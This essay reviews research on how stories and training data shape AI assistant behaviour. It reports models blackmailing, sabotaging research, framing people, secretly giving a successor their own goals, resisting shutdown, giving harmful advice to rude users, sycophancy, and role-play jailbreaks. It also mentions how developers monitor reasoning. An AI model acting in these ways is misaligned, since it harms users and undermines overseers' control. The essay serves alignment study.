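Stories may not be necessary. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Average misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on some 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced it only to 15%. When they generated new transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from explaining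 why an action is wrong, which a story can do through a character's thoughts and a chat can do directly.

The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail tests. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 because they had trained on scenarios similar to the tests. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did not train on scenarios like the tests, so its zero is better evidence that the newer methods work.

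### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause by changing the pretraining data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the text, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents showing AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving badly in one set and well in the other. These documents imitated many kinds of writing, including research papers, news articles, science fiction and film synopses.

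Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one that would help an AI gain power or protect itself. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new model follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The added documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

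| Text about AI in the training data | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, which supports the idea that ordinary web text teaches them to predict bad behavior from AIs. Adding good examples helped much more, even on questions that the new documents didn't cover. Adding bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions and raised the rate of bad choices only from 45% to 51% on the others. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so this increase could reflect more random answers as much as a learned preference for bad behavior.

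All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with added bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. If so, stories about evil AIs could help developers, as long as post-training follows.

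The models were small and answered two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues could train each version only once. They also found little evidence that fiction in particular helps. In a separate experiment, they added long stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, late in the training of models that had otherwise seen little about AI. These stories were much less effective than the documents about specific situations. The documents were more like the test questions, and much of the text in long stories is about scenery and other characters. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's reasons, or because Anthropic's models were larger, but nobody has compared the two kinds of story on the same model.

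### Should developers remove text about misaligned AI?

Some writers on AI safety want developers to filter stories about hostile AIs, and much of the discussion of AI risk, out of training data. They worry that models learn to behave badly from text predicting that they will, which Alex Turner called "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. Turner and others add that developers should change the training data and people should keep discussing the risks openly.

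Skeptics reply that post-training far outweighs any effect of stories in the training data. One skeptic proposed a toy model with only two personas, a good one and a bad one. In this model, discussion of misaligned AI might shift the odds between them by a factor of about four, while post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude more.

The figures from Tice and colleagues allow a rough check if we treat the share of bad choices as the probability of the bad persona. Removing text about AI lowered that share from 45% to 31%, which shifts the odds by 0.9 bits. Adding good examples lowered it from 45% to 9%, a shift of 3.0 bits. Post-training and the helpful prompt together lowered the ordinary model's share from 45% to 34%, a shift of only 0.7 bits.

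In this experiment, the pretraining text mattered more than post-training. But the post-training was fairly light. Its safety examples mostly dealt with users' harmful requests rather than AIs seeking power, and it didn't include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The skeptics may well be right about situations that a developer's safety training covers. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right about gaps, what a model learned in pretraining still has its full effect in situations that safety training doesn't cover.

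Another objection to filtering is that a model needs to know what bad behavior looks like. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably did not know the considerations involved in deception, whereas many of their examples of good behavior show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Critics add that a model that had never read about cheating on its training tasks might still discover how to cheat, and would then lack the context to correct itself. They also argue that it would be less useful for safety research or for advising governments about AI.

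Filtering may also be harder than it sounds. In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi explains that checking each document for harmful content is not enough, because models can infer a character by combining individually harmless clues.

The evidence so far favors adding good examples over removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues found that doing both worked about as well as only adding good examples. The examples also worked when they made up half of the last 1% of base-model training, so a developer could add them to an existing model. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues would still consider removing material that could help a model avoid detection, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

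### Stories without any AIs

Participants in this dispute mostly assume that an assistant learns how to behave from stories about AIs. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about people can have the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice.

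Another model then played the user in conversations on subjects that the stories hadn't covered. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave safe advice until the user insulted it, and then recommended bypassing the breaker. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

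Assistants can also pick up preferences that the characters in their training stories never express. In one set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested they disliked the work. After training on these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over one involving emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

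The researchers gave different types of character different quirks to find out which characters influence the assistant most. Helpful characters might start talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the assistant adopts more behavior from characters who resemble it. When they instructed the assistant to be dismissive, it favored the dismissive characters' quirk.

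In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people. This complicates the persona selection model, which treats training as evidence about which character the Assistant is. Stories about other people provide no direct evidence of that, and no familiar character responds to a prohibition by talking about bees. The researchers suggest that the language model learned how a helpful character responds in a certain situation and applied this when the Assistant was in a similar one.

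It also weakens the case for filtering out only stories about evil AIs. Most blackmailers in fiction are human, and such a filter would leave them in. If the affinity effect holds in ordinary training, a polite, knowledgeable adviser who betrays a client could influence an assistant more than a raving robot would.

How far this carries over to ordinary training is uncertain, because the stories in these experiments were artificial and made up most or all of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers mixed them with text more like ordinary pretraining data, the quirks transferred much less. However, *Story Imprinting* cites some evidence from real training data. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down, and one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

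## How strongly a trained assistant follows the plot of a conversation

If training on stories gives the Assistant a habit or a value, the Assistant brings it to every conversation. A base model also tends to follow the plot of the text it is given, and how much of that tendency remains after post-training is a separate question.

### The mask, the engine and the author

According to the persona selection model, post-training picks out and refines one of the base model's characters, the Assistant. If so, a developer who understood the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals could predict much of what a chatbot does. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus, and are unsure how complete it is. They compare several views of what else might shape the output.

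On one view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, often drawn as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. In an unfamiliar situation the network could stop playing the Assistant, and studying the Assistant would give no warning. The opposite view, which extends the argument of "Simulators" from base models to trained assistants, is that the network is a neutral engine and any goal in the output belongs to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn to change characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the characters has that aim.

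The network might also resemble an author whose story steers the character, an influence that Marks and colleagues call narrative agency. Their example is *Breaking Bad*, the television series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord. A chatbot could be continuing a similar story in which an assistant is sincerely helpful for many turns and then becomes corrupt. The Assistant in such a story has no plan to go bad, so interviewing it on the first turn would reveal nothing wrong. Nardo's waluigi, by contrast, is already lying while it is being polite.

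A trait should show up in many unrelated conversations, whereas narrative agency should depend on how far the plot has advanced. For example, the same request might get a good answer on turn 2 and a bad one on turn 40. But this could also happen because the model copies its own earlier wording or gives in to a persistent user. Evidence that the model is following a plot would have to include a development that the genre calls for and that neither the user nor the model's own habits would explain.

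### Outside the chat format

Post-training mostly teaches a model what to write in the Assistant's turns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the text much as a base model would. It closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then wrote the technical settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file that mixes code and text. Chat formatting doesn't always prevent this. When a user sent only the placeholder "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with Python code, apparently treating the chat as part of a program.

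Marks and colleagues count the notebook as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they see no sign of coherent goals in most such completions. The notebook also shows that a post-trained model still conditions on the kind of document it seems to be in. This supports the claim about genre but doesn't test whether the model follows a plot, because a settings file has none.

Other completions are hard to explain as pure prediction. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model found the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice (heads) or wrote a program to work out how best to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, including swaps of which task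 went with heads, Sonnet 4.5 consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

The Assistant's preferences can't affect a fair coin, and the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the bias toward heads. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict a world in which things go the Assistant's way. The last explanation is a form of narrative agency, but an odd one, because a novelist might prefer tails. An order to poison a city is a much better start to a plot than a dice problem.

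A simpler explanation is that post-training made text that leads to harm improbable in any context. When Marks and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the title and first step of instructions for making anthrax, again outside a chat, it changed the subject every time. Coin flips between two harmless tasks, one the model prefers and one it doesn't, would help to show whether the model is acting on a preference or only avoiding harmful text.

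### Characters who don't finish the story

A more direct way to look for a plot's influence on a model is to start the model in the middle of a story. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 new English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, none of which the models could continue from memory. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through, with its conflicts already in place, and had a model play all the main characters from there. Each character had a written persona with traits, secrets, relationships and goals. Other models, the same in every run, narrated the consequences and decided when the story had ended or stalled, but no model was assigned to steer the plot.

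Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each replayed all 40 stories. The human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the stories, but only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. The most common ending was a standstill in which the characters kept their goals and waited. In one script, a secretary gets an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses.

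To find out why, Zhang and colleagues selected 3,846 consequential choices by characters. For each, they removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories, and had the model choose again. A judging model rated both choices on a five-step scale: yielding, holding, pressing on, openly opposing someone, and crossing a line by force, threats, theft or deceit. Given the persona but not what the character did, it also marked which steps would suit that persona. The main analysis used the 2,824 choices by characters whose interviews during the story showed that their persona was still intact.

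On about three choices in four, what the model did without the persona also fit the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the step on only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model. The overlap between the model's default behavior and the persona's is probably due in part to the coarse scale. Personas called for pressing on in 53% of cases, and in 80% of those the model also pressed on without a persona.

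The model's default was more cautious than the persona called for on one choice in six and more forceful on one in ten. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When playing her, the model affirmed this in every interview but backed down when the persona called for a forceful act, exactly as it did without the persona.

The trained models' caution seems to have influenced them more than the plot did, since models that had read the first half of a story did not write something like the second half. But the experiment asked them for one character's next move, not for a good ending as an author would write it, and human actors without a script might stall too. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test base models, so the caution may not all come from post-training.

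The caution also has limits. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time overall, and 64% of the time with GPT-5.5. This result is easier to reconcile with the blackmail experiments, in which models did serious harm when the situation gave their character a strong reason to.

### Drift in long conversations

A plot may influence a model only in long conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles differed most along a range from ones like evaluator and consultant to ones like bard and ghost, and the Assistant was near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the Assistant, so a reply's position on it indicates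 how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate test, models that had moved further from the Assistant on one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When Lu and colleagues kept the activity from falling below roughly the Assistant's typical level, harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks dropped by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability.

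In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen 3 32B was developing a mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. The model eventually replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues attribute the replies to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The exchange also resembles a science-fiction story about a machine that awakens and the one human who understands it, but the user had been pushing for that story throughout. Plot-following would be the better explanation if the model had introduced a plot turn that the user hadn't invited, such as a betrayal, and nothing like that happens in their case studies.

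The latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis. It accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one, which is unsurprising because the message alone doesn't show where the previous reply fell. Users' messages also depend on the conversation so far, so some of their apparent effect may come from the plot. A cleaner test would put the same message at the end of very different conversations.

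Models can also return to the Assistant persona. After a user told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, it gave unethical answers for several turns. The user later asked for some ordinary explanations, and as Qwen gave them, its activity moved back into the Assistant's range. When then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns, although nothing in the plot had reformed the broker. This is hard to reconcile with Nardo's conjecture that a bad character, once revealed, seldom gives way to a good one.

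### When Claude talks to Claude

The best-known example of conversations that keep ending in the same place comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behavior. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space to represent silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

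These conversations read like a plot in which two machines meet, wonder what they are, and transcend themselves. This pattern can even displace an assigned task. In automated safety tests that gave Claude a job or a role, about 13% of conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for darknet nodes and dead drops and ended with Zen phrases.

However, a slight bias and a feedback loop could produce the same result without a plot. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to having an image generator copy a picture, then copy the copy, hundreds of times. A bias too small to notice in one copy eventually dominates the picture. On this account, training Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious produced a character who is "kind of a hippie", and two copies of Claude in conversation reinforce this tendency in each other. If each reply were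 10% more rapturous than the last, to use an invented figure, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as rapturous as the first. A user who changed the subject would break the loop.

Another of Anthropic's results fits this account better than a plot-driven one. When the two copies could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. If they had been following a story toward transcendence, one would expect them to continue until they reached it. The chants and emoji may appear because two courteous characters have nothing left to say and can't end the conversation.

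Different models drift toward different topics when talking to copies of themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes later tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). The figure for Opus 4 is probably lower than in earlier tests because these tests counted only a conversation's main topic, not every mention of consciousness. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two copies of GPT-5.2 keep revising a "Growth Contract"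 that neither can fill in.

These models were presumably trained on many of the same stories, so their different endings more likely come from differences in post-training. *On the functional self of LLMs* suggests that a model acquires a lasting character that resembles the Assistant but isn't identical to it. If so, the endings would reflect each model's traits rather than the plot of the conversation.

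In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found similar differences under more controlled conditions. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and compared the replies using numerical representations of the text. These representations were similar across models at the start, but each model's conversations ended in a distinct region, whatever the topic. The pattern held when neutral roles replaced the debaters' opposing ones, and when Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with new random seeds.

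When different models talked to each other, habits spread from one to the other. Claude Haiku 4.5's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and GPT-4o mini's partners became more flattering. But when copies of a model talked without assigned sides, their opinions settled rather than becoming more and more extreme. Feedback therefore doesn't amplify every bias, and the simple account of spiritual bliss doesn't explain why feedback amplifies some and not others.

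### Lighthouses

Trained models often write similar stories when users ask for one. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and a lighthouse appeared in 51.2%.

The models' stories differed from the ones they had read most often. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in recent English novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the training data of OLMo, the only one of the four models whose data is public. The 11 words were rare in its web text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of them. The share of stories with at least one of the words was 3.0% in the example dialogues, 8.0% in the data that taught the model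 which answers people prefer, and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content, so Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training favors the safest stories, but they haven't tested this.

The stories are alike in more than their characters' names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a method that removed 95% of excess name repetition across 20 models, yet stories that began from a bare request still converged. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) found that popular Chinese models continued novels with very similar plots, and describes a common pattern in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. By contrast, the characters in ANIMASK mostly stood still. The comparison is rough because the models and stories were different, but a model may follow a plot much more closely when it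 writes the story than when it only chooses one character's next action.

None of this shows that ordinary tasks turn into stories. Hamilton and Mimno measured how often a lighthouse appears when someone has asked for a story. Narrative agency would require models to start following a story when nobody has asked for one, and that could be rare even if every requested story were identical. If requests for code regularly turned into such stories, programmers would have noticed. Even base models seem to handle the two kinds of task differently. Liu and colleagues found that removing the story features from Gemma and Llama harmed story completion more than removing random features did, but caused no comparable harm on a test of elementary science.
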